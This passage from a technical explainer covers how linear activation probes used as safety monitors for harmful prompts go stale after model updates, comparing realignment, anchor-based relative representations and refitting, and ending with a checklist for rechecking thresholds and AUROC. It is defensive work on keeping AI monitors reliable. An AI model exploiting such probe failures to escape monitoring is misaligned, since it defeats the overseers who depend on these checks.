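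Realignment can also fail to restore the ranking. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that followed probes through the fine-tuning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment recovered much of the lost performance, but realigned probes sometimes did worse than refitted probes or even unrepaired ones.

### Measuring angles to shared examples

The developer can also prepare for updates by training the probe on something less tied to one model's coordinates. A relative representation describes a text by how its activation relates to those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For anchors a₁ to aₖ, it is the list of angles

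r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

A linear probe then takes these k numbers as input instead of the activation. Suppose a text's activation points at 30 degrees in a plane and two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The representation is (30, 60), the angles between the activation and each anchor. If an update rotates everything by 40 degrees and the developer recomputes the anchors, the representation is still (30, 60).

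Adding a constant vector changes the angles between vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (1, 1) to each reduces the angle to about 37 degrees. So the method doesn't automatically correct the kind of shift that breaks thresholds.

Bakker and Louizos tested it on the refusal fine-tunes described above. They measured angles either in one layer at a time or between vectors that joined the activations from six layers. The table shows the range of the average drop in AUROC across four fine-tuning set-ups, in points out of 100.

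| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The six-layer version held up best, perhaps because it reads six layers together, but the comparison includes no ordinary probe that reads all six, so it can't confirm this. The fact that rotation preserves angles probably doesn't explain the result. The anchors' activations in this table came from the original model, so if the update had simply rotated everything, the angles would have changed, and recomputing the anchors on the updated model should have helped. It did help the one-layer probes on the 7B model, but with recomputed anchors the six-layer probes on the 3B model lost more AUROC in some cases (5.8 points instead of 3.3 after QLoRA on 512 examples).

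Relative representations are more clearly useful when an unrelated model replaces the old one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, but in the main tests an ordinary probe trained on one did no better than chance on the other. Bakker and Louizos's anchor-based probes, which read all layers together, kept 85% to 99% of their AUROC above 0.5 when moved between models. To move a probe, they only had to run the anchors, usually 300 texts, through the new model.

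Transferring a probe can fail even when the new model represents the property well. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Losses were also often larger at low false-positive rates than in AUROC. Bakker and Louizos didn't test whether an old threshold still worked.

### Refitting with labels

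When an update changes the direction a probe measures, the most direct repair is to refit the probe on the updated model. The developer can reuse labels that describe the texts but needs new labels for the model's own responses, as with successive checkpoints during training.

How much refitting helps depends on how stale the probe was. Refitting recovered nearly all of the AUROC that Duan's stale probes had lost. Tsatsos's probes had lost very little, but a new probe still did 0.006 to 0.033 better than the old one on the same updated model. Shire and Kim's refitted probes typically gained only 0.002. Their problem was mainly the threshold, so refitting would have been a lot of work for little improvement.

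A refitted probe produces scores on a new scale, so it needs a new threshold. It may also have learned a different shortcut than the old probe did. If refitting doesn't restore the AUROC, the signal may be gone, or the model may now represent it at another layer or nonlinearly.

### What to check after an update

The evidence supports the following steps:

1. Before the update, save the harmless prompts that set the threshold, a set of labelled harmful prompts, and the old model's activations on both. Realignment is impossible without the old activations or the old model.
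2. Run the harmless prompts through the new model, in the format it will receive in use, and count how many the old probe flags at the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's 156 tests across layers, this caught 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate on other prompts had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%.
3. Score the labelled harmful prompts as well, and compute the AUROC. This detects a probe that has gone quiet, as in the update of Mistral Instruct.
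4. If the AUROC has held but the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold. If the AUROC has fallen, refit the probe where suitable labels exist or realign the activations where they don't, and then set a new threshold.
5. Test the repaired probe on harmless and harmful prompts that played no part in the repair.

A probe that seems stable with a loose threshold can fail with a strict one, so it needs testing at the false-positive rate the monitor will use. In the example with normal scores, adding 1 to every score multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by nine but a 5% rate by only five.

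Measuring the similarity of the two models' activations is a poor substitute for these tests. Centred kernel alignment is a common similarity score that equals 1 for activations with the same geometry. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was at least 0.99 at every layer Shire and Kim tested, but the false-positive rate tripled.

If a developer has too many probes to test at once, Duan's results can help decide the order. One model predicted staleness from the type of update, the layer and the probe's original quality. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe quality than the best simple baseline. Probes on quantised models can be tested after those on fine-tuned models, but their thresholds still need checking, because Duan measured how well the probes ranked texts after quantisation and not how many harmless texts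 they flagged at a fixed threshold.
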